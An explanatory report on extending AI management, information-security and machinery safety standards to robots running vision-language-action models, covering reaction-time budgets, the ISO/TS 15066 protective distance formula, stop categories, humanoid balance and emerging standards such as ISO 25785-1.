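# Extending international AI safety and data security standards to robots and other real-time physical systems

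## Two families of rules and the machines that fall under both

A real-time physical system, such as an industrial robot, drone or self-driving car, is a machine that senses, decides and moves under time limits, where a late response can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Many of these systems now run embodied AI, which is learned AI that perceives and acts through a physical machine (the industry often calls it "physical AI"). *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel of automotive and robotics engineers, defines it more simply as AI that can do something physical.

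A robot with a learned controller falls under two families of international rules, both drafted mostly with other products in mind. Standards for AI and information security were developed for software, whose errors appear on a screen, where somebody can often correct them before they do harm. Machinery safety standards were developed for equipment such as presses, cranes and robot arms, where an error can injure someone directly.

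### A warehouse robot and its loop

Consider a warehouse robot with a wheeled base, one arm with a gripper, two cameras, a laser scanner (lidar) that measures distances around the base, and an on-board computer. People walk the same aisles. A worker tells the robot to fetch a blue crate from a shelf and put it on the packing table.

The robot's controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), an AI model that turns camera images and instructions in words into robot movements. In each cycle, the cameras record the shelf, the scanner measures the space around the base, and sensors in the joints report where the arm is. The VLA combines the images with the worker's instruction and outputs target positions for the joints and a speed for the wheels. Motor controllers turn those targets into electric current, which moves the arm and wheels. By the time the sensors read again, the scene has changed,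 partly because of the robot's own movements. The crate may have slid a little, or someone may have stepped into the aisle. The cycle repeats many times a second until the crate is on the table.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on embodied AI, attributes the difference between robots and ordinary software to this closed loop, in which the physics of a moving machine can amplify an error before anything corrects it. A robot that confuses two crates may pull the bottom one out of a stack, whereas a chatbot that confuses them produces a wrong sentence. The survey also explains that filtering harmful text, the usual protection for language models, does little here because the filter does not check whether a movement respects the limits of the joints or the people nearby. The instruction "Fetch the blue crate" would pass any such filter even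 if the arm's shortest path ran through a worker's shoulder.

### What the software family requires

The central AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, which ISO describes as the first international standard for AI management systems. A management system is an organisation's set of policies, roles and procedures, so the standard applies to a company, not a product. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard requires top management to set an AI policy. The organisation must assess its AI risks by a method that gives consistent results, choose controls to treat those risks, and justify in writing which controls it includes or excludes. It must also assess how its AI systems, including through foreseeable misuse, could affect individuals, groups and societies.

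All this applies to both the company that builds the warehouse robot and the one that uses it. None of it sets a braking distance or a maximum gripping force. Safety appears in an annex, as one of eleven objectives that an organisation might choose to pursue. Another annex addresses this limit by stating that AI systems also contain other technology, and that companies should manage safety for the system as a whole with the help of their own sector's standards.

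Two further documents help with the risk assessment. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk but contains no requirements that an auditor could check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers similar ground in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023, which it is now revising. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, list robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers" among their examples. The note describes a plan and contains no requirements yet.

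Information security has its own management standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which covers three properties of information: confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (nobody has wrongly altered it) and availability (it is there when somebody needs it). In the warehouse, these apply to the camera footage, the map of the aisles, the VLA and the server that coordinates the robots. How much each property matters depends on the setting. In the talk *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, Belliardi (2026), secretary of the committee that writes industrial automation standards, lists them in the reverse order and calls availability the most important. For the warehouse, a missing or false map of the aisles is worse than a leaked one because it can send the robot into a rack.

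### What the machinery family requires

Machinery engineers begin with the ways a machine can hurt someone. Under the general method in ISO 12100, they list these hazards, estimate the risk of each, and reduce it, first through the design, then through guards and protective devices, and last through warnings to the user. The warehouse robot's list would include an arm striking a head, a wheel running over a foot and a crate falling.

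The two families also define "risk" differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, so a company could list a missed sales target and a crushed hand in the same risk register. In machinery safety, risk combines how often a harmful event happens with how severe it is. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to use its own sector's definition but does not require it to.

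Better design removes some hazards, and the control system has to deal with the rest. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on the control system doing this correctly. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, is built around safety functions, which are specific protective actions such as an emergency stop. According to an overview of the standard (IEC, 2022), the hazard analysis determines what each safety function must do, and the risk assessment determines how dependably it must do it. In the overview's example, a pressure vessel could burst, so a valve must open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. This function must reach safety integrity level (SIL) 2, with a 150-fold reduction in risk. The four SILs limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, and each level requires roughly ten times the risk reduction of the one below. ISO 13849 sets similar requirements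 for machine controls, using a related scale of performance levels (PL) from a to e.

The warehouse robot needs functions of the same form. For example, when the scanner detects a person closer than a set distance, the wheels and the arm must stop within a set time, with a set SIL or PL. The deadline is part of the requirement, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent.

These standards also emphasise specifying in advance what a control system must do. In the 1970s designers worried mainly about parts wearing out. As systems became more complex, they focused more on systematic failures, which people introduce through a wrong specification, a software error or a careless modification. IEC cites a British study of 34 control system incidents. The specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, and more than 60% of the failures were in the system before it went into service. The sample is small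 and comes from chemical plants and machinery, not learned robots, but it shows why specifications matter. Nobody writes one for each of a VLA's movements, because its behaviour comes from training examples.

Some kinds of machine have more specific standards, which take precedence over the general ones. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), known as ISO 10218-1, covers the industrial robot by itself, as partly completed machinery. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application, from design and integration to disposal. The two are separate because an arm that is harmless with a sponge in its gripper is dangerous with a knife. Part 1 therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot" and holds that only an application can prove safe for work alongside people. Part 1 now includes cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. Its clause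 headings include emergency stops, speed monitoring and stopping distance, but none mentions AI.

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public and where the operators are working adults. ISO 13482 covers service robots, for personal or commercial use. Which standard applies therefore depends on where the robot is used. In a closed stockroom, the warehouse robot is an industrial robot (its driving base may also come under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks). If it restocks a shop during opening hours, it becomes a service robot, even with the same arm and the same VLA. A revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft in the approval phase and will replace the 2014 edition. ISO's robotics committee is also working on common requirements for both kinds of robot, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was still a working draft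 in April 2026.

### Safety and security

In the IEC definitions that Belliardi compares, safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, and security is freedom from unauthorised access and from unauthorised or accidental change, destruction or loss. Engineers often simplify this by treating accidents as safety problems and attacks as security problems. That is good enough for most purposes, though the IEC's definition of security also covers some accidents.

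Safety and security are hard to separate for robots. Feng and colleagues describe an attacker who fires laser pulses at a lidar. The attack is a security incident and the collision that follows is a safety incident, but an unlucky reflection could have caused the same false reading without an attacker. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both ideas. AI developers have added another meaning, since for a chatbot "safety" mostly means that the model does not produce harmful text.

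Safety and security depend on each other. The draft of a new overview of IEC 62443, the main series of standards for industrial cybersecurity, states that a control system cannot be considered safe unless it is also secure. Belliardi, speaking in a personal capacity, thinks security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing are more urgent than functional safety standards and further behind.

### Standards, laws and the bodies that write them

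Most of these texts come from two organisations. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, whose experts draft the texts in technical committees. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same for electrical and electronic technology. They share a committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). A different ISO committee, TC 299, handles robots, and an IEC subcommittee handles functional safety. This division of labour partly explains why the two families differ so much. SC 42 and the IEC's functional safety experts are now drafting a joint standard, ISO/IEC 22440, on AI in safety functions.

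Standards, unlike laws, are voluntary, but safety regulators treat international standards as a measure of what is reasonable, and a law can give a standard legal effect. The European Union does this with harmonised standards. A product that follows one is presumed to comply with an EU law, and its maker relies on that presumption in the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows, before sale, that a product meets the requirements. A European standard counts as harmonised only once the European Commission has published a reference to it under a particular law. The Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), shows that it became a European standard in 2026, but that alone does not make it harmonised.

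For road vehicles, by contrast, governments negotiate rules in a United Nations forum known as WP.29, and its UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them. A self-driving car can therefore be subject to a legally binding international rule on an issue where the international standard for a warehouse robot is voluntary.

### Three stages, four layers and more than thirty standards

Feng and colleagues divide the history of robot safety into three stages. Functional safety came with industrial robots and deals with faults in components and software. Physical safety came with robots that work next to people, and it limits the force and pressure of a contact. Behavioural safety, the newest stage, concerns harm from a robot's decisions when every component works as designed. Each stage adds to the earlier ones. The warehouse robot still needs a dependable stop and a gripper that cannot crush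 a hand, but it also needs some assurance that the VLA will not make it reach across a worker. Feng and colleagues describe behavioural safety as the least codified of the three.

The survey divides an embodied AI system into four layers to show where such problems arise. The right-hand column of the table matches these layers with the rules described above.

| Layer | In the warehouse robot | Rules with the most to offer |
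|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical interaction | Cameras, lidar, motors, gripper, battery | ISO 10218, ISO 13849 |
| 2. System and middleware | Operating system, drivers, internal messages | IEC 61508, IEC 62443 |
| 3. Algorithm and decision | The VLA, planning, motion control | ISO/IEC 42001, without technical limits |
| 4. Cloud, edge and data | Fleet server, training data, software updates | ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 |

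Layer 3 has the thinnest coverage. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* reports that some standards exclude AI from high-integrity functions altogether, which protects people only as long as another part of the machine can keep them safe. The layers are a tool for analysis, and Feng and colleagues do not present them as the only possible division. Failures often cross between layers. For example, bad training data in layer 4 can cause a faulty arm movement in layer 1.

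The World Economic Forum's April 2026 article *AI is interacting with the real world* counts more than 30 safety and cybersecurity standards that govern physical AI, most of them meant for predictable systems without AI. No single robot has to meet all of them, because they span cars, medical devices, industrial control and general AI governance. The assumption of predictability matters more than the number of standards, because it also applies to the machinery family. Belliardi lists ways machine learning complicates classical safety work: the same input can give different outputs, engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident, and a repair may mean retraining a whole model instead of patching one component.

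### Software assumptions that fail for machines

The software family has more to unlearn. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) compares office computing with the computers that control physical processes. Its authors wrote for factories and utilities, but most of their contrasts hold for the warehouse robot too, and embodied AI adds a few more:

- Office software can put up with some delay, whereas a late stop command may reach the wheels after the wheels have reached somebody's foot.
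- A restart clears many software faults, but an arm that loses its controller in the middle of a lift still has a crate in the air.
- Office security puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first, while around machines human safety comes first and no security measure may impair it.
- Strict access control protects a database, yet anyone who stands near a robot must be able to stop it without a password.
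- Administrators can install patches promptly and often automatically, but new software for a machine needs thorough testing, a planned outage and sometimes a fresh validation.
- An office computer has room for extra security programs, which on a robot may take computing time that the control loop needs.
- Office equipment lasts three to five years and industrial equipment often 10 to 15, sometimes longer than the supplier provides patches.
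- A harmless sentence gives a harmless answer in most software, but it can still set off a dangerous movement.
- Data that nobody has altered can mislead a robot all the same, if it is out of date or no longer matches the aisle.
- A user can correct a wrong answer on a screen, and no correction undoes a collision.

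## Time limits: how delay becomes distance

The software assumption that delay is tolerable is the easiest of these to test with numbers. People and robots keep moving while the computer works, so every delay corresponds to a distance, which machinery engineers can calculate with a formula.

### Deadlines, worst cases and jitter

A deadline is hard if a late response counts as a failure, and soft if it is only less useful. The warehouse robot has both kinds of deadline. If the VLA needs an extra half second to plan its grip on the blue crate, the crate reaches the table half a second later. But if the stop command comes half a second late after somebody steps into the aisle, the robot may hit them.

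For a hard deadline, engineers need the worst-case response time, which is the longest time that can pass between an event and the machine's response. The average can be short even when the worst case is long. Suppose a controller responds in 60 milliseconds (ms) in 999 cycles out of 1,000 and takes 2 seconds in the remaining one. Its average is 62 ms, but about once a minute the robot does not react for 2 seconds, during which someone walking at 1.6 metres per second (m/s) covers 3.2 m. Engineers call the variation in response time from one cycle to the next jitter. It can occur when another program occupies the processor or a message arrives late.

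According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), the functional safety standards ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 already require worst-case times for everything that contributes to a safety function, with margins for jitter and hardware faults. Bricher and Müller measured delays for four learned methods of finding people in camera images. The robot's controller flashed a light bulb in view of the camera, and they timed how long the robot then took to slow to a safe speed. The longest delays occurred when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to go through most of its processing twice. Depending on the method, the maximum was between 305 and 812 ms, during which a person walks 0.49 to 1.30 m. They measured each method for only five minutes, so longer delays could still occur.

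A requirement on accuracy leaves a similar gap. Suppose a rule requires a robot that takes ten images a second to recognise people in 99% of them. If the errors are scattered, the robot usually corrects each one with the next image, a tenth of a second later. If they cluster, for instance because the system does not recognise someone who is kneeling, the robot may miss the same person for as long as they kneel, even though its score is also 99%. Task scores from simulation can leave out time altogether. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulator pauses while the model computes, whereas people in a real aisle keep moving.

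### The protective distance formula

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. In one of them, speed and separation monitoring, the robot tracks its distance to the nearest person and slows down or stops before the gap becomes too small. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out how the specification calculates that gap. For constant speeds, the formula is:

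S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Protective separation distance, the smallest permitted gap between person and robot | to be calculated |
| v_h | Speed of the person towards the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| T_r | Reaction time, from the person's approach to the start of braking | 0.1 s or 0.5 s |
| T_s | Stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill | 0.3 s |
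| v_r | Speed of the robot towards the person | 1.0 m/s |
| S_s | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance, how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.2 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the measured position of the person | (see C) |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | (see C) |

With a reaction time of 0.1 s, the person walks 0.64 m before the robot stops. The robot moves 0.10 m before it starts to brake and 0.15 m while braking. The last three terms add 0.2 m, for a total of 1.09 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the total rises to 2.13 m. The person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s until the brakes engage, so each extra 100 ms of reaction time adds 0.26 m.

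A robot that reacts quickly can work much closer to people, even at high speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of short-range sensors, gives the example of an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts within 4 ms, and takes at most 100 ms and 50 mm to stop. Its protective distance is 0.236 m before adding the intrusion and uncertainty terms.

The formula is more binding than it used to be. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions of ISO 10218 in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They found that the 2025 edition of Part 2 moves the distance calculation into Annex L, which is normative, so a company that claims to follow the standard for this kind of operation has to apply it.

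The formula accounts for accuracy through Z_d. In Bricher and Müller's experiment, the slowest method was also among the most precise at locating people, and the robot finished its screwing task as quickly with it as with the fastest method. A limit on latency alone would have excluded a system that worked well. But the formula has no term for a person the sensor misses completely, and Bricher and Müller report that one approach failed to find people in certain poses.

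The result also depends on how fast a person approaches. If no sensor measures this, engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre, but a running person is faster than either. Engineers can calculate S once from worst-case values or update it continuously from measured speeds. A fixed S is simpler but makes the robot slow down more often than necessary.

### Slow models and fast control loops

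A large model cannot compute every small correction to a motor in time, so robots divide the work between loops that run at different speeds. Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. A conventional controller carries out the chunk while faster loops in the joints keep the arm on its path. Feng and colleagues' four-layer scheme places the VLA one layer above the real-time operating system that keeps the fast loops on schedule.

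In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined a VLA that processes 30 images a second with movement commands at up to 480 a second. Their robot caught a falling pen in every trial and could react in under 200 ms, about as fast as an average person. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) similarly separates fast and slow tasks on drones. The model produces a steering command in about 51 ms, while a one-sentence description of the scene takes about 150 ms and runs in the background at lower priority.

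A joint controller that runs 1,000 times a second can correct a small deviation within milliseconds, but it has no camera and cannot detect a person, so its speed does not shorten the robot's reaction to one. For the protective distance, T_r has to cover the whole chain from the sensor that detects the person to the brakes, including all of the VLA's computing time if the VLA is part of that chain.

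### How fast current VLAs run

According to Jung and colleagues, delicate handling tasks require about 30 cycles a second (30 Hz), or 33 ms per cycle. They tested four VLAs on a desktop graphics card and on a Jetson AGX Orin, a low-power computer for robots, and none came close to that rate. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured 18 open models on two newer onboard computers. Faster results exist for individual models. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 32 Hz, and *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) calculates that the widely used model π0 could reach 19 Hz on a Jetson Thor, but does not measure it.

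| Source | Hardware | Time per inference | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, four VLAs | RTX 4090 desktop card | 117–396 ms | 2.5–8.5 |
| Jung and colleagues, four VLAs | Jetson AGX Orin | 304–2,603 ms | 0.4–3.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, 18 VLAs | Jetson AGX Thor | 77 ms–6.3 s | 0.16–13 |
| Xu and colleagues, 18 VLAs | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | 114 ms–17.9 s | 0.06–8.8 |
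| Ma and colleagues, π0-level VLA | One consumer graphics card | about 33 ms | 30 |
| *TurboVLA* | RTX 4090 desktop card | about 31 ms | 32 |
| *LiteVLA-H*, steering command only | Jetson AGX Orin | 51 ms | 19.7 |
| *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, π0 | Jetson Thor (calculated) | about 53 ms | 19 |

If the robot relied on the slowest model on the Orin to detect the person in the aisle, the warehouse robot would need a protective distance of about 7.6 m. Even that is too low, because the person might appear just after the camera takes a picture.

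Xu and colleagues found that model size accounted for at most 15% of the variation in speed, while the number of steps a model must take in sequence mattered far more. VLA-0, which writes out its movements as 208 number tokens one after another, was 53 times slower than GR00T N1.7, a model of similar size. Models that write out their reasoning before they act spent about 91% of their time on that reasoning. A cap on the size of onboard models would therefore do little to guarantee a quick response.

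A model can also generate movements at a high rate and still react slowly. Xu and colleagues count a model as keeping up if it generates movements as fast as their test environment executes them, at 20 a second. Only 10 of the 19 configurations met this standard on the Jetson. But a model that outputs 50 movements at a time would meet it even if each inference took almost 2.5 seconds, during which the model would not respond to anything new.

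Robots can hide some of the delay by starting the next inference while still carrying out the previous chunk. In 43,200 simulated runs, Jung and colleagues found that this made robots up to 3.9 times faster, but success rates fell by as much as 56 percentage points because the robots acted on older images.

### When the model runs in the cloud

A remote data centre can run a larger model, but sending images there and movement commands back takes time. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) therefore counts data collection and remote processing as part of the reaction time in the distance formula. Xu and colleagues give unreliable wireless connections and the privacy of camera images as further reasons to run VLAs on the robot.

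A dropped link is more serious than a slow one. The robot still holds the rest of its current chunk, which can last up to 2.5 seconds at 50 movements and 20 a second. At 1.0 m/s, the wheels would carry it 2.5 m on a plan it can no longer update. The robot also cannot detect the failure immediately. It has to wait for a set time without a message, and if its protection of people depends on the link, that wait becomes part of T_r. A 300 ms wait adds 0.78 m to the required distance, and if the wait has no limit, no distance is large enough.

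The robot, or equipment beside it with a guaranteed response time, should therefore detect people and issue the command to stop. The cloud can handle tasks with soft deadlines, such as deciding which crate to fetch next. If the link to the cloud drops, the robot must be able to finish its movement safely or go to a safe state without help.

### China's humanoid standards

China has written timing figures into national standards for humanoid robots. CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that the market regulator announced the first six standards in October 2026 and that they apply from 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements: general principles, perception of the environment, decision-making and planning, motion control, and manipulation. The sixth covers simulation platforms for testing, so that different companies' results are comparable. JRJ's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准* (2026) reports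 that the motion control and manipulation parts are voluntary.

E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the motion control part, explained its figures in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026):

- The robot must update the information on its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second.
- It must recompute its whole-body motion at least every 20 ms.
- The control cycle in each joint should be no longer than 1 ms, which is a recommendation.
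- Near people, the suggested maximum speed is 0.5 m/s, about half an adult's strolling pace.

The first three figures mainly concern whether the robot can move properly. E Lei says that below 200 updates a second a humanoid can barely move, or moves awkwardly. One cycle of each loop takes 26 ms in total. In that time, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s and a person approaching it get about 5 cm closer. In the 305 ms that Bricher and Müller measured for their fastest method of detecting people, they would get 64 cm closer. The published figures thus limit a small part of the delay and include no maximum time between when a person appears and when the robot starts to brake.

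The speed limit shortens the distance the robot needs, but it does not change the person's own movement, which accounts for most of that distance. If the warehouse robot with the 0.5 s reaction time drove at 0.5 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s, it would save 0.25 m before braking and a little more during braking. Cutting the reaction time by 100 ms at the original speed would save 0.26 m.

Other parts of the series set success rates. A robot should grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time and fragile or easily deformed ones at least 85%, and it should extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy. These figures let a buyer compare two robots that now come with incompatible claims. E Lei calls them a floor and not a ceiling. They don't measure how long a robot takes to respond after a mistake.

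### What a timing clause would have to specify

The same delay is harmless on a slow cart and dangerous on a fast arm, so an AI standard could not sensibly set one time limit for every machine. ISO 10218-2 offers a better model. Hartmann and colleagues note that its 2025 edition requires the instruction handbook to state the response time of each safety function. The formula then gives the protective distance. An AI standard could require the same for any learned component that a safety function depends on, but it would have to define more precisely how to measure response time.

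A standard that sets a time limit would first have to define when timing starts and stops. *TurboVLA* reports 32 Hz, but that figure covers only the time from when the images are in the graphics card's memory to when the computed movements are in the same memory. It excludes preparing and transferring the images, which can take a large share of the total time. In an optimised version of GR00T N1.7, Xu and colleagues found that preparing the input took 39% of the total. For safety, timing should start when a person comes within the sensor's range and stop when the robot starts to brake.

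The clause would also need a maximum delay, with a limit on how often the system may exceed it. *TurboVLA* and *VLA-HWBench* both report medians, which half of all runs exceed. One objection is that nobody can prove a maximum for a large model on a graphics processor, and measurements only show the longest delay so far. That is a good reason to give functions with hard deadlines to simpler components with predictable timing instead of the VLA. The standard would then have to state which functions may wait for the VLA.

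Operating conditions also affect response time. The Orin can run at 15 to 60 watts, and Jung and colleagues found that lowering its graphics processor's clock speed cut energy use by 24–32%, so manufacturers have a reason to slow it down. Longer outputs also take more time. Any declaration of response time should therefore specify the computer, its power setting, the model version, the longest permitted output and any network connection involved. The clause should also state how long the robot waits for an answer before it treats the deadline as missed.

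For the warehouse robot, such a declaration could read, "When a person enters the scanner's range, braking starts within 150 ms, at performance level d, without the VLA or a network connection." With the other values from the example, the required distance is 1.22 m. An inspector could check the braking delay with a timing circuit and the distance with a tape measure.

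## Stopping safely: emergency stops, falling robots and human oversight

The distance formula covers the time until the robot stops and assumes that a stationary robot is harmless. A chatbot can refuse a request or lose power in mid-sentence with little physical risk, but a machine that loses power while moving can keep moving or fall. Its designers therefore have to define a safe state, in which the machine poses no unacceptable risk, and a way to reach that state from whatever the machine is doing.

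### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop by what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | In the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once | The brakes clamp and the robot comes to rest wherever its momentum takes it |
| 1 | The motors brake under control, then the power goes off | The robot slows down along its path and then switches off |
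| 2 | The motors brake under control and stay powered | The arm holds its position and can carry on immediately |

Category 0 depends on the fewest components, since a relay can cut the power even if all the software has crashed, but nothing then controls how the machine comes to rest. Category 1 is gentler but needs a working controller until the braking is over, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power regardless. Category 2 saves time after an interruption, but a fault could still move a powered arm, so something has to check that it stays still. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment.

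These categories suit machines that stay in place when the power is off, such as a press or an arm bolted to the floor. Even then, stopping is more complicated if the machine is holding a load. An ISO technical report on grippers advises that loss of power should not lead to loss of the load. A spring that keeps the gripper closed would achieve that, but it would also keep a trapped hand in the gripper.

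### Robots that fall over

Cutting the power to a robot that balances can make it fall. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE. A fixed arm is in a conventional safe state when its joints are braked and its power is off, but a humanoid in the same condition may topple because the pose in which its joints lock may not be stable. The average humanoid in the group's data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, which is large and heavy enough to trap a child or a frail adult underneath it.

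The American company Agility Robotics met this problem with Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, which created a new hazard because the robot fell when it lost communication with the controller. The company later moved the controller onto the robot and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled halt before the power went off or when it lost communication. The onboard controller is rated at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Even so, every Digit at a customer's site worked behind physical barriers.

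A humanoid can stay upright only with its motors running, so a category 2 stop, which keeps the motors powered, seems the natural choice. The robot then stays safe only while its battery lasts and its balance controller works. If it has to wait for long, it needs a pose it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling, and enough time to reach that pose.

### Vehicles and the minimal risk condition

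A self-driving car that stops suddenly in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Engineers therefore aim for something more modest than a safe state. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the traffic, the car may stop in a parking space, on the hard shoulder or, if the steering has failed, in its current lane.

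Who brings the car to a minimal risk condition depends on the level of automation. At level 3, a human driver has to take over on request, while at levels 4 and 5 the system must reach that condition without help. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car starts to stop by itself if the driver does not respond, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 m in those 10 seconds, so the automation has to keep driving competently in the meantime.

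Choosing the wrong way to stop can itself injure someone. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 m. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a side collision, but the only acceptable response with a person under the car was to stay still.

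Mobile robots could borrow the idea of ranking several possible stopping places. For the warehouse robot, the best might be its charging bay, followed by the side of the aisle and then wherever it is at the time. The Cruise case shows that the ranking has to depend on the robot's information about its surroundings, and that the robot needs a default for when that information is doubtful.

### Why existing standards do not cover balance

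Prather and Keller trace the gap in robot standards to an unwritten assumption that a robot's base is fixed or stable without power. The American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, does not exclude legged robots, but it addresses only one cause of tipping, a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. ISO 13482, for service robots, refers to stability tests for wheelchairs. Many standards also prohibit stops that create new hazards, but a walking humanoid may need to take another step or swing its arms before it can stop.

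The usual measures of reliability also fit humanoids badly. Safety integrity levels and performance levels are based on dangerous failures per hour, which works for a relay that wears out. But a humanoid can fall with every component in working order, because its balance also depends on the floor, its load, its posture and how hard somebody bumps into it. A robot that is pushed once an hour and recovers from 99 pushes in 100 would fall once every 100 hours on average. Performance level d, the usual requirement for the main safety functions of industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Not every fall endangers someone, but if each one did, the robot's failure rate would be 10,000 times the limit.

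The study group recommends measuring stability first and setting safety limits afterwards. Its sample tests include pushing a standing robot, sending it over uneven ground, loading it with different weights, and making it fall to see how it lands. In September 2025 the group knew of no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids. A year later, the technology site iXBT.com reported on a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Such tests make it possible to compare robots, but Prather and Keller caution that nobody has shown that a humanoid that passes them will do as well in a real workplace, where it performs several tasks at once.

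They also sketch how the protective distance might change, as an illustration rather than a recommended requirement. When someone approaches, the robot could plant both feet and stay practically motionless, inside a zone that extends the robot's own height in every direction. For a robot 1.8 m tall, adding that zone to the 1.09 m from the earlier example gives about 2.9 m. The sum is crude, but it shows that how a robot can fall may matter more than how quickly it reacts.

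### ISO 25785-1

ISO's robotics committee is writing a standard for robots that balance. MTA, a British manufacturing association, circulated the proposal for comment until April 2025. The proposal identified a gap between three existing standards. ISO 3691-4, the driverless truck standard, excludes robots that balance, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. A humanoid carrying boxes in a factory therefore had no ISO safety standard of its own, although companies were already using such robots.

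The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have any number of legs, wheels or arms, so the standard covers two-wheeled balancing robots as well as humanoids. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots that people ride, wear or steer entirely by remote control, and those that handle dangerous loads such as molten metal. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace. A parallel working draft for other industrial mobile robots excludes balancing ones, so the two should not overlap.

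ISO lists ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), so the requirements can still change. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028. A European adoption project, DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, began in January 2026.

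Until then, manufacturers have to piece together requirements from standards for other machines. Prather and Keller accept this as a temporary measure but warn against picking and choosing clauses. For example, the limits on force and pressure for contact with people come from work on single arms, and nobody knows how they would apply to a humanoid that leans or falls on someone. Research alone may not fill the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards.

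### Digit 5

Agility presented its fifth-generation humanoid, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026. The company designed it for what it calls cooperative safety, which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers. This is a narrower claim than safe physical contact. The commercial reason is to save floor space. Chief business officer Daniel Diez argues in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that no warehouse can surround each of 150 robots with its own plexiglass walls.

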